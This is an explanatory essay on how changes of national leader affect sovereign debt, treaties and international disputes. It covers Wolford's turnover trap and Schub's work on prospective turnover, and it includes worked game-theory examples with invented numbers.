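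Lienau's argument fits the theory of inference better than a rule of strict continuity does. A successor that refuses to pay for a predecessor's palaces gives lenders little evidence about its type, provided they believe its reasons. But any government short of money can claim to be refusing on principle. Gill notes that observers suspected Ecuador of this when it repudiated some of its bonds in 2008. He also points out that Lienau explains how the norm of continuity constrains governments, but does not try to explain why some repudiate while others in similar circumstances pay.

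Lenders can also hold a repudiation against a country for decades. In 1834 the government of Queen Maria II of Portugal repudiated bonds that her defeated rival, Dom Miguel, had issued during a civil war. The money had paid for the war against her, a reason lenders might well have accepted, but French bondholders organised a boycott, and bankers in Paris could hardly sell new Portuguese loans. According to Oosterlinck, the two sides reached a settlement in 1891, 57 years later and after several changes of monarch.

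### Treaties and alliances after a change of leader

Treaties also bind the state, but a government can usually leave one legally by giving notice. Allies therefore have to ask whether a new leader will want to stay. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that new leaders are more likely to break an alliance if they depend on different supporters than their predecessors did, and that democratic institutions weaken this effect.

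A change of leader does not always bring a change of supporters. If a general who has made an alliance hands power to his deputy, and the same officers and landowners back both, the deputy has much the same reasons to keep the alliance. If a trade union movement brings down the general instead, the new leader answers to people who may have gained nothing from the alliance. The Whigs and Tories, who borrowed on different terms in England after 1688, also answered to different supporters.

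*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the argument to economic sanctions and votes in the UN General Assembly. In both areas, as with alliances, democracies changed policy less than other governments did when a leader with different supporters took over. Leeds and Mattes attribute this to the way democracies choose leaders and make policy. A candidate who needs a majority cannot stray far from the average voter's views, and a president who wants a new policy often has to persuade a legislature.

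Trade was the one area where a leader with new supporters made a change of policy more likely in both democracies and non-democracies. This may be because tariffs directly help some industries and hurt others, so the groups that put a new leader in office have a lot to gain from a reversal.

Steady policy is also a looser test than keeping a promise. A government may vote the same way at the UN for decades without ever promising to, and it may change its trade policy while observing every treaty it has signed.

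### American withdrawals

The United States fits poorly with the view that democratic institutions keep policy steady when leaders change. President Obama brought the country into the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016. President Trump withdrew with effect from November 2020, and President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Trump also withdrew in 2018 from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and Biden's negotiators failed to restore it.

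Both reversals followed a change of party, and in both cases the earlier president had made the promise without a Senate vote. Democratic rules slow a new leader only when the promise has gone through them. That explanation has limits, because in January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

Iran's conduct suggests that partners adjust. During the talks of 2021 and 2022, its officials asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave the nuclear agreement again, and the Americans answered that no president could give one. Iran's demand may have been partly bargaining, since a government can gain by claiming to distrust the other side.

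Surveys show how much people abroad blame a president and how much they blame the country, though they measure general opinion, not trust in particular promises. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, a median of 22% trusted Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, compared with 64% for Obama at the end of his presidency. Favourable opinion of the United States fell less, from 64% to 49%. After Biden took over, confidence in the president rose from 17% to 75% across 12 countries, and favourable opinion of the country rose from 34% to 62%.

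So the country's image moved between a third and a half as far as the president's. The quick recovery helps a country whose last leader was unpopular, but it does little to reassure a partner who needs a promise to last. If each party has an even chance of winning every presidential election and reverses the other's climate policy, a ten-year promise that a president makes in the first year of a term has a 25% chance of lasting without interruption, because it has to survive two elections. A partner who thinks the current president is entirely sincere might still discount the promise by three-quarters.

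### Devices that bind a successor

Ratification, a legislature's formal approval of a treaty, helps screen out treaties that the next government is less likely to want. A US treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which normally means votes from both parties, so the next president is more likely to want a treaty that passes. The need for ratification can also stop a treaty from taking effect. In 1924 Britain's Labour government negotiated a treaty with the Soviet Union, but the Conservatives won power a few months later and refused to ratify it.

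Legislation adds an obstacle, because a successor must persuade the legislature to repeal it. Taft noted that American courts must follow a statute that overrides an earlier treaty, even if foreigners lose rights they held under the treaty. But an international tribunal would still enforce those rights, because a state cannot escape a treaty by changing its own law.

Collateral protects a lender only if the government cannot take it back. Tinoco's congress pledged revenue from the post, the telegraph and stamped paper to redeem its new banknotes. The pledge did not help the Royal Bank, because the government that cancelled the notes also collected the revenue. An asset in a foreign bank, or one that a foreign court can seize, protects lenders better.

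The bank's experience also shows why lenders like foreign courts. After Tinoco fell, the provisional government barred Costa Rica's courts from hearing the bank's lawsuit. The restored congress later lifted the ban, but it had also reorganised the supreme court and chosen its judges soon after passing the Law of Nullities. Taft held that foreigners need not rely on a court that had to apply a constitution restored after they made their contracts, though he did not accuse the judges of bias.

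Creditors can do more damage through foreign courts than they once could, but Gill notes that most of a government's assets remain at home, out of their reach. American judges barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders until it had paid those who had rejected its debt restructuring, and President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's government defaulted again in 2014 rather than comply. Those creditors were paid only after Mauricio Macri replaced her and Argentina settled in 2016. Gill cites research that attributes the long refusal largely to party identity rather than economic interest.

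### Bargaining when an election is near

The prospect of turnover also shapes the promises that governments make in the first place. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model a government that negotiates with a foreign one, faces an election and may then see a successor reopen the deal. Their working paper, *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018), sets out the steps:

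1. The foreign government offers a payment in return for a project, such as opening a market or carrying out a reform.
2. Voters keep the incumbent or elect a rival, knowing which of the two is more hostile to the project.
3. Some event, such as civil unrest, changes how costly the project is at home.
4. Either government may propose a new payment. If the other refuses, the old payment stands, and the home government decides whether to continue or walk away.

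A hostile party's one advantage for voters is that its threat to walk away is more believable, so it can extract more money. But it may abandon a project that voters would rather keep. Voters are drawn to the hostile party when the existing payment is small and they want a better one, but prefer a friendly party that will preserve the payment when it is already generous.

An election can help a deal go through. Suppose a project costs a friendly government 10 and is worth 9 to the foreign one. No payment makes both better off today, so they would not normally sign. But a payment of 9.5 leaves each side only 0.5 worse off, and signing improves the friendly party's chance of re-election, which both want. If each values that improvement at more than 0.5, they sign. The model predicts this only when the election is close enough for the deal to affect the result.

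An upcoming election can also prevent a deal that would otherwise make sense. Suppose a project would cost a hostile government 14 and is worth 16 to a foreign government. A payment of 15 would benefit both. But once voters have a good deal, they no longer need a tough negotiator, so the hostile incumbent becomes more likely to lose. A larger payment raises that risk further, so the incumbent refuses if the vote is near.

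The effect depends on voters responding to the deal. If the election result doesn't depend on the negotiations, then in the model the two sides sign if and only if the project is worthwhile today, and the foreign government pays the least that the current government will accept, whoever is likely to win.

Greece's first bailout, in 2010, shows how harsh terms can help produce a hostile successor. The government that negotiated it had a majority of under ten seats. Voters hated the austerity that followed, and the governing party lost 119 seats at the next election. In January 2015 the anti-bailout party Syriza took office and reopened the terms. More systematic evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, which demands milder labour reforms for loans negotiated within six months of an election. That matches the model, though a lender that only wanted to avoid protests before a vote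 might do the same.

Buisseret and Bernhardt's model also shows that a hostile opposition party can weaken a government's bargaining position when the obstacle to a deal is an election. As the party becomes more extreme, fewer voters support it, so the foreign government worries less about a hostile successor and may offer less. This challenges Thomas Schelling's long-standing argument that a negotiator gains from a hostile legislature at home, because the other side must offer more to get a deal ratified.

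Everyone in this model knows how much each party dislikes the project, so nobody has a reputation to gain or lose. A real foreign government also has to guess what an untested opposition would do in office, and its guess will depend on how earlier governments from that party treated the promises they inherited.

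## Why new leaders and their rivals are drawn into conflict

A foreign rival often does not know how much a new leader would risk to avoid giving way. The political scientist Scott Wolford argued that this uncertainty gives both sides reasons to act in ways that make war more likely, even if neither wants one.

### The turnover trap

*The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models bargaining between an incumbent leader and a foreign rival when successors may replace the incumbent. Leaders of the same state can differ in their resolve, and the rival cannot see how resolute the current one is. The incumbent's chance of losing office depends on how they bargain and on how any conflict turns out.

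*Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe, 2012) quotes Wolford's account of why each side takes risks. The rival has a reason to make "probing demands", which test how much the new leader will put up with. New leaders have a reason to show resolve early, because "they will receive better bargains over time". Irresolute leaders have the same reason, so some of them refuse demands they would rather accept. Because the rival knows this, it discounts a show of firmness and may press again, and a leader who is resolute has to fight to prove it.

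Amanda Licht, who later worked with Wolford on the subject, explains in Binghamton University's *Turnover test* why new leaders and their rivals can be drawn into conflict even though both would rather avoid a costly war. The rival is tempted by the concessions it could win from a weak newcomer, while the newcomer fears that looking weak once will mean giving up a great deal later. As a result, new leaders behave more aggressively than experienced leaders with the same resolve. The article's example is the 2017 exchange of threats between Donald Trump, then newly in office, and Kim Jong Un, who had inherited power in North Korea from his father.

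### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers in a game much like the one in Renshon and colleagues' appendix. It is simpler than Wolford's model because the rival cannot choose how much to demand and, for now, nothing that happens affects whether the leader stays in office.

A new leader owns two islands, each worth 100. The rival may demand one this year and the other next year. Each time, the leader either gives up the island or fights for it. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, so fighting is worth 50 minus the cost of the war.

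| | Cost of war | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute leader | 30 | 20 |
| Irresolute leader | 80 | −30 |
| Rival | 100 | −50 |

Giving up an island is worth 0 to the leader. Fighting is worth more than that to a resolute leader and less to an irresolute one. The rival gets 100 if the leader gives way, loses 50 if the leader fights, and gets 0 if it makes no demand. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is resolute. The leader values next year's island at 90% of this year's.

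If there were only one island, no irresolute leader would fight for it. The rival's expected payoff from making a demand would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, so it would make one, and the risk of war would be 30%. The rival makes a demand whenever the chance of a fight is below two-thirds.

An irresolute leader has a reason to bluff by fighting for the first island, because the rival may then leave the second one alone. The leader loses 30 by fighting but gains 90 if the rival stays away. If no irresolute leader ever bluffed, the rival would take any fight as proof of resolve, and bluffing would bring a net gain of 60. If they all bluffed, the rival would learn nothing from a fight and would demand the second island anyway, so the bluffers would have fought for no benefit.

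In equilibrium, irresolute leaders bluff just often enough to leave the rival undecided after a fight. This means the rival must then believe that the leader is resolute with probability two-thirds. If *p* is the chance that an irresolute leader bluffs, Bayes' rule gives

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × p) = 2/3, so p = 0.15 / 0.7 = 21%

The rival has to leave the second island alone one time in three, because a one-third chance of gaining 90 exactly offsets the 30 that an irresolute leader loses by bluffing. If the rival backed off more often, every irresolute leader would bluff.

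The chance of a fight over the first island is now 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.21, or 45%. The rival still expects 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 50 = 32.5 from a demand, so it demands the island. War over the second island happens only if the leader fights for the first, the rival demands the second anyway, and the leader really is resolute. The probability is 0.45 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 20%.

| | Risk of war, first island | Risk of war, second island | Expected number of wars |
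|---|---|---|---|
| The rival knows the leader's resolve | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The rival does not know, but nobody bluffs | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| The rival does not know, and some leaders bluff | 45% | 20% | 0.65 |

Bluffing more than doubles the expected number of wars. Some of the extra wars involve irresolute leaders who would rather have given up an island. The others involve resolute leaders who have already fought once and have to fight again because the rival thinks they may have been bluffing.

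The rival's initial belief makes a large difference.

| Initial belief that the leader is resolute | Chance that an irresolute leader would fight a first demand | Risk of war, first island | Risk of war, second island |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 15% | 7% |
| 30% | 21% | 45% | 20% |
| 40% | 33% | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Once the rival's initial belief that the leader is resolute passes 44%, so many leaders would fight for the first island that the rival waits until the next year to make a demand. By then, irresolute leaders have no later island to protect, so they stop bluffing. In this range, bluffing delays the risk of war by a year without changing the expected number of wars. Renshon and colleagues find the same pattern with their own numbers, for initial beliefs between a quarter and a half.

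### Why time in office usually lowers the risk

Wolford concluded that conflict becomes less likely the longer a leader is in office, if conflict would do the rival enough harm. As the rival learns about the leader, it gains less from testing the leader, and the leader gains less from bluffing. In the worked example, with an initial belief of 30%, the risk of war falls from 45% to 20%.

The rival's costs also matter. If war cost it only 40, fighting would be worth 10 to it, so it would demand every island from every leader, however resolute. Irresolute leaders could not gain by bluffing, and the risk of war would stay at 30% each year.

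Dafoe gives two reasons why leaders care less about building a reputation the longer they are in office. First, each new action changes observers' beliefs less. In the earlier example of officeholders who keep promises, a newcomer's first kept promise raises observers' belief that the newcomer is reliable from 30% to 46%, but the sixth raises it only from 93% to 96%. Second, leaders usually have fewer years left in which to benefit from a reputation, especially if the constitution limits their terms.

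The two reasons lead to different predictions about age. If hardening matters more, the effect should be strongest among young leaders and those new to politics, whom observers know least. If the shrinking future matters more, it should be strongest among old leaders.

Neither reason always applies. If observers think a resolute leader would never back down, a single retreat destroys a reputation, however long it took to build. A ruler who seizes power but has a weak hold on it may expect to have more time left in power after five years than on the first day. Observers can also become less sure of a leader again. Dafoe expects reputations to decay as coalitions and preferences shift unseen. He also expects an upheaval, such as a change in the balance of power, to give even established leaders a reason to prove themselves again.

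Dafoe knew of no test of Wolford's predictions when he wrote. Researchers have since tested them on the record of international disputes, but Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, warn that such records tend to obscure the harm of losing a reputation because of how leaders choose their disputes.

### When a dispute can cost a leader their office

In the example so far, the leader's actions don't affect their chance of staying in office. In Wolford's model they do, and this can raise or lower the risk of war, depending on what causes leaders to lose office.

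Suppose there is only one island, and staying in office is worth 60 to the leader. If voters remove leaders who give up territory, an irresolute leader who gives way loses, on average, 60 times the chance of removal. When that chance is above 50%, the leader loses more by giving way than the 30 lost by fighting, so even an irresolute leader fights. A rival that knows this will leave the island alone. A rival that underestimates the voters' anger will demand the island, and the leader will fight.

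Now suppose that voters forgive concessions but always remove a leader who loses a war. The leader has an even chance of losing, so this lowers the value of fighting by 30 on average, to −60 for an irresolute leader and −10 for a resolute one. Both therefore give up the island, and the rival gets what it wants without a war.

Domestic politics affects how much a rival can learn from a leader's choices. When voters punish every concession, a rival who sees a leader refuse to concede learns little about that leader's own willingness to accept the losses of war.

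### When the successor starts afresh

An irresolute leader in the two-island example bluffs only to protect the second island. If the leader may be out of office by next year, bluffing can gain at most 90 times the chance of still being in office. When that chance is below one-third, the gain is less than the 30 lost by bluffing, so an irresolute leader has no reason to bluff. Only resolute leaders then fight for the first island, and the risk of war over it falls from 45% to 30%.

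But what the rival has learned about a leader no longer applies once that leader leaves office. If the successor is drawn independently from the same pool and expects two disputes, the rival's belief returns to 30% and the risk of war over the next island rises back to 45%. A country that often replaces its leaders may spend much of its time in this dangerous early period.

The successor's reputation starts at 30% whether the outgoing leader fought or gave way, so even a leader who cares about the country's future has no reason to fight a war to help whoever comes next. That changes if some of the reputation carries over. With a persistence of 0.5, a successor to a leader who fought for the first island starts at 48%, high enough to deter the rival from making a demand in the first year. A successor to a leader who gave way starts at 15%, and the rival makes a demand at once.

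Dafoe notes that leaders may care about what happens to their family, party or country after they leave, and may try to build a reputation that outlasts them. They can do so only if foreign observers expect successors to resemble them. The survey experiments on resolve suggest that people do expect this to some extent.

### When the next leader may reopen the deal

Turnover can also cause war even when everyone knows how resolute each leader is. A *commitment problem* arises when both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (Wolford 2012) models a successor who can renegotiate inherited settlements and an incumbent whose concessions affect whether they stay in office. A rival therefore has to consider how long a deal will last and who will be in charge afterwards.

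Wolford finds that the result depends on what the successor would be like. The numbers in these cases are again invented.

- **A successor of similar resolve.** The rival would give up at most 60 of a stake worth 100 to avoid a war, but the incumbent will lose office with anything less than 65. The rival gains nothing by helping her survive, since the next leader would drive the same bargain. She demands 65 and the result is war.
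- **A more resolute successor.** The rival expects to get 60 from its next deal with the incumbent but only 30 from a deal with her successor. If a concession of 10 now raises her chance of survival from 50% to 90%, it is worth 0.4 × 30 = 12 to the rival. The rival makes the concession, although the incumbent was not resolute enough to force it.
- **A less resolute successor.** The rival expects 30 from the incumbent and 60 from her successor. Fighting now costs it 10 more than a deal would, but raises the chance that she loses office from 20% to 70%, which is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15. The rival attacks to get rid of her.

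A rival that looked only at the current leader would get the last two cases wrong. It would expect to press an irresolute incumbent hard and to treat a resolute one with care.

*Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) considers a peaceful incumbent, a dove, whose likely successor is a hawk who would do better in a war. In the model, the rival state attacks the dove rather than treating her generously to keep her in office, because a sufficiently decisive war produces a settlement that the hawk cannot reopen.

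Suppose a province yields 10 a year for ten years. A dove governs this year and a hawk will take over next year. A rival would have a 60% chance of winning a war against the dove and a 30% chance against the hawk. A war costs each side 5, and a war this year would settle who gets the revenue for all ten years. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 to the rival.

The dove could offer the rival all of this year's revenue, which is 10, but she cannot commit the hawk to a deal. From next year, with 90 still at stake, the hawk could expect 0.7 × 90 − 5 = 58 from fighting and would leave the rival at most 32. Peace is therefore worth at most 10 + 32 = 42 to the rival, so it attacks even though it knows the dove wants peace.

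In this war, the rival's expected share is 55 and the dove's country's is 35. Both sides would do better under a ten-year deal that gave the rival 60 and the country 40, if the hawk were certain to keep it. Ratification, foreign courts and collateral can sometimes make such a deal believable. The risk of war also depends on how likely the hawk is to take power. If the dove had an even chance of staying, peace could be worth as much as 55.5 to the rival, and it might wait.

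Expected turnover can also favour peace. According to PoliSciData's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace*, a summary of research, states may put up with a costly peace when a change of leader in the rival state becomes more likely, because they may not have to pay to deter that rival for long. For example, a state that expects to spend 10 a year on arms for ten years might prefer a war that costs 60. If there is an even chance each year that a friendlier leader will replace the hostile one, the state can expect to spend only about 20 on arms.

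### What the trap depends on

*Same as the Old Boss?* (Wu, Licht and Wolford 2021) argues that the turnover trap arises only when the new leader's resolve is uncertain enough and both sides expect to deal with each other again. How leaders come to power affects both conditions, so some changes of leader are more dangerous than others. The trap also requires that resolute leaders have no easy way to prove their resolve. The two-island example shows what happens when each condition is missing.

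A rival that is nearly sure how resolute a new leader is has little reason to test them. If the rival initially sees a 2% chance that the leader is resolute, the risk of war over the first island is 3%, because the rival demands the island and almost every leader gives it up. At 70%, the rival makes no demand. The trap also depends on uncertainty about the leader personally, so it is weaker where a general staff or a ruling party decides when the country fights.

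If neither side expects another dispute, an irresolute leader has no reason to bluff. The trap disappears, but the risk of war falls only to 30%, because the rival still can't tell which leaders will fight.

An easy way to reveal resolve would also remove the risk, but a speech would not work because an irresolute leader can make the same one. Irresolute leaders must lose more by sending the signal than they would gain from being thought resolute. Being thought resolute from the start would save an irresolute leader both islands, worth 100 + 90 = 190. A signal that left an irresolute leader 200 worse off and a resolute one 50 worse off would therefore work, and the rival would demand islands only from leaders who did not send it. Few actions hurt irresolute leaders that much more than resolute ones, and a new leader may have no time to take one before the rival's first demand.

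A leader's earlier record in the army or in domestic politics can partly fill this gap without further sacrifice. If that record raised the rival's initial belief from 30% to 70%, the rival would leave both islands alone. A record of giving way at home would lower that belief, and the rival would demand both islands with little fear of a fight.

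## What the record of disputes shows about new leaders

If Wolford is right, disputes should turn violent more often under new leaders than under established ones. Political scientists have tested this on records of *militarised disputes*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Few such disputes become wars. According to The World's *The leftovers* (2021), an account of this research for general readers, tensions usually ease even when a new leader and a foreign rival have provoked each other. Most of the studies therefore look at the risk that a threat leads to shooting, which is much more common than war.

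### Demands that nobody makes

A record of disputes leaves out every demand that a rival considered and then dropped. If reputations deter rivals, many of those demands were dropped because of a reputation.

An invented example shows how misleading the record of disputes can be. Suppose leaders with a firm reputation would fight over 90% of important issues and 30% of minor ones if challenged, while leaders with a weak reputation would fight over 40% and 20%. Important and minor issues are equally common, and a rival makes a demand only if the chance of a fight is below half. Rivals would then challenge firm leaders only on minor issues and weak leaders on both, so each group would fight in 30% of its disputes, even though firm leaders are more willing to fight over either kind of issue.

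| | Firm reputation | Weak reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of issues the leader would fight over | 60% | 30% |
| Demands that rivals make, per 100 issues | 50 | 100 |
| Share of those demands that lead to a fight | 30% | 30% |

A firm reputation has halved the number of demands. A researcher who looked only at the disputes that took place would miss this, because both kinds of leader fought equally often in them, and might conclude that reputation does not matter.

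Wu and Wolford call this problem *strategic censoring*. Most earlier researchers looked for the harm done by losing a reputation, which censoring tends to hide. A weak correlation between past retreats and later trouble therefore neither refutes nor supports the theory that reputations matter. If researchers explained away every disappointing result by pointing to missing cases, the theory would be untestable, so they need a prediction they can check against the recorded cases.

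### From threats to force

In theory, leaders care most about their reputations when observers know least about them. Wu and Wolford found that militarised disputes were more likely to escalate to the use of force soon after a change of leader or regime, and that this risk declined with time. The decline appeared where the states could reasonably expect further disputes, which fits the theory.

The example of the leader with two islands shows why it matters that they measured escalation. The rival always demands the first island, and 45% of those demands end in a fight. In the second year it makes a demand of every leader who gave way and two-thirds of those who fought, or 85% of all leaders, and about 24% of those demands end in a fight. The number of demands therefore falls by only 15% from one year to the next, while the share that lead to fighting falls by nearly half.

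Wu and Wolford found that both kinds of change raised the risk, so their results do not show that reputations belong only to leaders or only to countries. The survey experiments on resolve point the same way. But the two effects can be hard to separate, because a revolution usually brings in a new leader along with new institutions.

Dafoe looked for the same early danger by comparing each leader's early disputes with that leader's later ones. This removes lasting differences between leaders that could mislead, since those who stay in office longer may be more cautious or govern more peaceful countries. Dafoe predicted that leaders early in their time in office would be more likely to use force in a dispute, have longer and deadlier disputes, win more of them and keep more of their security commitments. He tested these five predictions on four subsets of the data. The results consistently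 supported them, and most were statistically significant.

The prediction about winning helps rule out other explanations. Leaders who worry about their reputation hold out longer, so their opponents give way more often. New leaders who were merely clumsy might get into more fights, but they would have no reason to win more of them. Dafoe found that none of the most plausible alternatives predicted the whole pattern. The prediction about commitments has weaker support because it did not come from his formal models.

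Dafoe and Devin Caughey also compared American presidents from the South with the others. They argued that Southern culture attaches more importance to a person's reputation for standing firm. Under Southern presidents, the United States was twice as likely to use force in a dispute, its disputes lasted twice as long, and it was three times as likely to win. Southern and non-Southern presidents got into disputes at the same rate, so counting disputes alone would not have revealed the difference.

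The comparison covers at most 36 presidents, though, and only 10 to 12 pairs when Dafoe and Caughey matched each Southerner with a similar non-Southerner. They ran 96 versions of the test, varying, for example, whether George W. Bush and Harry Truman counted as Southern. In the median version, a result this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff.

Tests based on time in office have another weakness, because several things change as a leader's tenure lengthens. Game Theory 101's lecture note *Leaders, Uncertainty, and Tenure* uses tenure to measure uncertainty, since foreign governments have had less time to gather intelligence on a new leader. But a leader's position at home changes too. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, model supporters who grow more loyal the longer a leader lasts, because they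 expect to receive more benefits. This effect is strongest where the leader depends on only a few people. Democratic leaders in the model are reluctant to enter disputes unless they are in danger of losing office, when they may gamble on one.

Tenure could therefore affect conflict even if foreign governments learned nothing about the leader. If reputation causes the danger early in a leader's tenure, that danger should depend on whether the two states expect further disputes with each other, whereas if loyalty at home causes it, it should depend on how secure the leader is, whoever the opponent. Wu and Wolford's finding about expected future disputes favours the reputation explanation.

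### Heirs and outsiders

Some new leaders are better known than others, and some are more likely to be in office for the next dispute. In *Same as the Old Boss?*, Wu, Licht and Wolford sorted new leaders by political system and by whether they came from the predecessor's coalition of supporters. They studied strategic rivals, states that see each other as threatening competitors, from 1918 to 2007. The risk that a dispute would escalate fell over a leader's time in office only for democratic leaders from outside the old coalition and autocrats who had inherited it.

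The table sets out the reasoning, as Binghamton University describes it.

| New leader | What rivals know | Chance of meeting again | Early danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic heir | A good deal, since the party is the same | Good | No |
| Democratic outsider | Little | Good, because terms are fixed | Yes |
| Autocratic heir | Little, since nobody holds the heir to the old policy | Good, because the regime is fairly secure | Yes |
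| Autocratic usurper | Little | Poor, because the usurper may soon fall | No |

Rivals may consider it a waste of time to test a usurper, who is busy with enemies at home. Data on leaders' careers support the point about enemies at home. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, presents data on the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. Leaders who came to power irregularly, for example in a coup, were more than three times as likely as others to lose it irregularly. Of the leaders whom domestic opponents forced out irregularly, only about one in five avoided exile, prison and death over the following year. Usurpers therefore have good reason to deal with threats at home before starting disputes abroad.

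The danger around autocratic heirs is more surprising, because an heir has the old ruler's supporters and sometimes his upbringing, so the old ruler's reputation should carry over and his record should help predict what the heir will do. Licht argues that an autocratic heir, unlike a democratic one, need not serve the same constituencies and is "free to operate as they please". Licht's example is Bashar al-Assad, who took over Syria from his father in 2000. People first saw him as a genteel, Western-educated doctor, but he later proved willing to wage war. The danger also fits the influence theory of Renshon and colleagues, in which less of a reputation passes to a successor where the leader alone decides.

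Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that leaders who keep their predecessor's supporters are less likely to break alliances. That does not show that heirs are safer in a dispute, because the study measured whether leaders keep a policy, while Wu, Licht and Wolford measured whether disputes turn violent. An heir may keep his father's allies while rivals still do not know how many casualties he would accept.

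According to Inkstick's *The leftovers*, Wu, Licht and Wolford found changes of leader a bit less dangerous overall in democracies than in autocracies. Licht reads the results as evidence that voting a government out brings real change, along with a greater danger of unwanted conflict, though scholars often expect a change of leader in a democracy to matter little abroad. But the danger alone cannot show that policy has changed, because a rival's doubts are enough to cause it even if the new government behaves exactly like the old one.

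### Whom rivals challenge

Escalation takes two sides, so it does not reveal which one started the dispute. In *Move First to Avoid the Worst*, the political scientist Chen Wang asked instead when foreign rivals single out new leaders for military challenges. Earlier theories disagreed. A rival might see an inexperienced leader as easy to exploit, or might avoid challenging one so keen to look tough.

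Wang argues that the rival's response depends on how it expects policy to change. If the new leader seems more hawkish than the last, the rival thinks conflict is likely anyway and would rather have it early. If the new leader seems more dovish, the rival hopes for better relations and does not want to provoke a newcomer who has a strong reason to retaliate.

He tested this on rivalries since the Second World War in which the targeted country had an elected leader. Only leaders to the right of their predecessors faced a high initial risk of being targeted, and that risk fell over time. Left-right position is a rough measure of hawkishness, since some right-wing leaders care mostly about taxes.

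Wang's result and that of Wu, Licht and Wolford seem to conflict when a left-wing party takes over from a right-wing one. One implies that disputes should escalate easily at first because the new leader is an outsider, and the other that rivals should not target her because she is a dove. Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. For example, rivals might challenge a new hawk in 10% of years, with 30% of those challenges leading to force. They might challenge a new dove in only 4% of years, but 40% of those challenges might lead to force because she feels a need to prove herself. A larger share of her disputes would escalate, but the yearly chance of force would be 1.6% for her and 3% for him.

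The turnover trap and Wang's account also differ on the rival's motive. In the turnover trap, the rival probes because it hopes the newcomer is weak, while in Wang's account it acts early because it fears the newcomer is tough. Researchers could test this by comparing left-wing and right-wing outsiders in the same data. If rivals are looking for weakness, they should challenge the left-wing doves at least as often as the right-wing hawks.

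Wang also studied friendly approaches, using a computer-coded record of events between states. Rivals made more of these approaches to leaders who were further left than their predecessors, but only as those leaders spent longer in office. He suggests that rivals hold back at first because an early deal could weaken a new dove's support at home, and because an ignored offer would embarrass the rival in front of its own public. A new dove may therefore receive few threats or offers in her first months.

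Conflict after a change of leader may also have causes other than the rival's beliefs, such as the new leader's position at home. The theory in *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), a study of ancient China, concerns the domestic constraints that successors face when they first take power, however strong they are in absolute terms. For instance, a new king who has yet to win over his father's generals cannot choose freely between war and peace, whatever foreign courts think of his courage.

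If such constraints drive conflict, its timing should depend on how long they last, and a ruler could not change that timing by proving his resolve. Wu, Licht and Wolford also give domestic politics a role, but in their account it works partly by shaping what other states expect, because a ruler in trouble at home may not be in power for the next dispute.

### Waiting for the next leader

Schub, in *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace*, studied the period before a leader leaves office. A state can be willing to put up with a costly peace because its rival's leader may change, even if the next leader will be no cheaper to deter on average.

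Take a state that must spend 10 a year for ten years to deter its neighbour, or can end the threat now with a war that costs 80. It attacks, because ten years of arms would cost 100. Now let the neighbour's leader be certain to leave after one year, and let the successor cost either 2 or 18 a year to deter, with equal probability. The average is still 10, but the state can now wait and see. If the successor is cheap to deter, it pays 18 over the remaining nine years, and if not, it fights for 80. The expected cost of waiting is

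10 + 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 80 = 59

This is less than 80, so the state keeps the peace for now.

Schub tested the idea on rivals' military spending, leader changes and wars. The World reports that where a country spent heavily on its military, two changes of leader in the previous ten years, compared with none, made a rival about 2 percentage points less likely to go to war with it in a given year. Where spending was low, changes of leader had no measurable effect. If the yearly risk of war fell from 5% to 3%, the risk over ten years would fall from 40% to 26%.

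Schub and Wolford may both be right about the same country at different times, since a rival might wait for an ageing dictator to die and then test his successor. But Schub's measure does not separate these periods neatly, because a country with two changes of leader in ten years usually has a fairly new leader, while a country with none has had the same one for at least a decade.

The trap predicts more danger around newer leaders, but Schub finds less war, at least with heavily armed countries. For those countries' rivals, the hope of another change of leader may outweigh the temptation to test the current one. But Schub counted wars, while Wu and Wolford studied the use of force more generally, so rivals could be testing new leaders with clashes well short of war.

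### Old settlements and old partners

New leaders also inherit the settlements of earlier disputes. Goemans and colleagues studied 122 crises in which states returned to an old dispute, from a list compiled by the political scientist Christopher Gelpi. Gelpi had found that the state making the new challenge was more likely to comply or seek a compromise if the earlier crisis had ended in a legitimate settlement.

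Goemans and colleagues added the leaders' names. In 51 of the crises, the same two leaders faced each other again, and in 27 neither leader had been involved before. The old settlement had a moderating effect only when the challenging state still had the same leader, and new leaders disregarded it.

They offered this as an illustration of their data, not a full analysis, and selection may explain some of it. A new leader who is content with a settlement has no reason to reopen the dispute, and so does not appear in the list. The new challengers who do appear probably already disliked what their predecessors had accepted.

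A change of leader can also help to end a rivalry, though political scientists disagree about what kind of change is needed. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) argues that a fundamental cause is a shift in the groups that support the leader, because a rivalry burdens some groups more than others. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that only a change in a country's governing institutions should be expected to end a rivalry, and that earlier researchers often confused such changes with new leaders or new coalitions.

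The two sides disagree about how to explain the same outcome. On the institutional view, a new leader's preferences may produce friendlier policies without ending the rivalry. The other state has reason to be cautious. If it disarmed because of one friendly president, it would be exposed when the next one reversed course.

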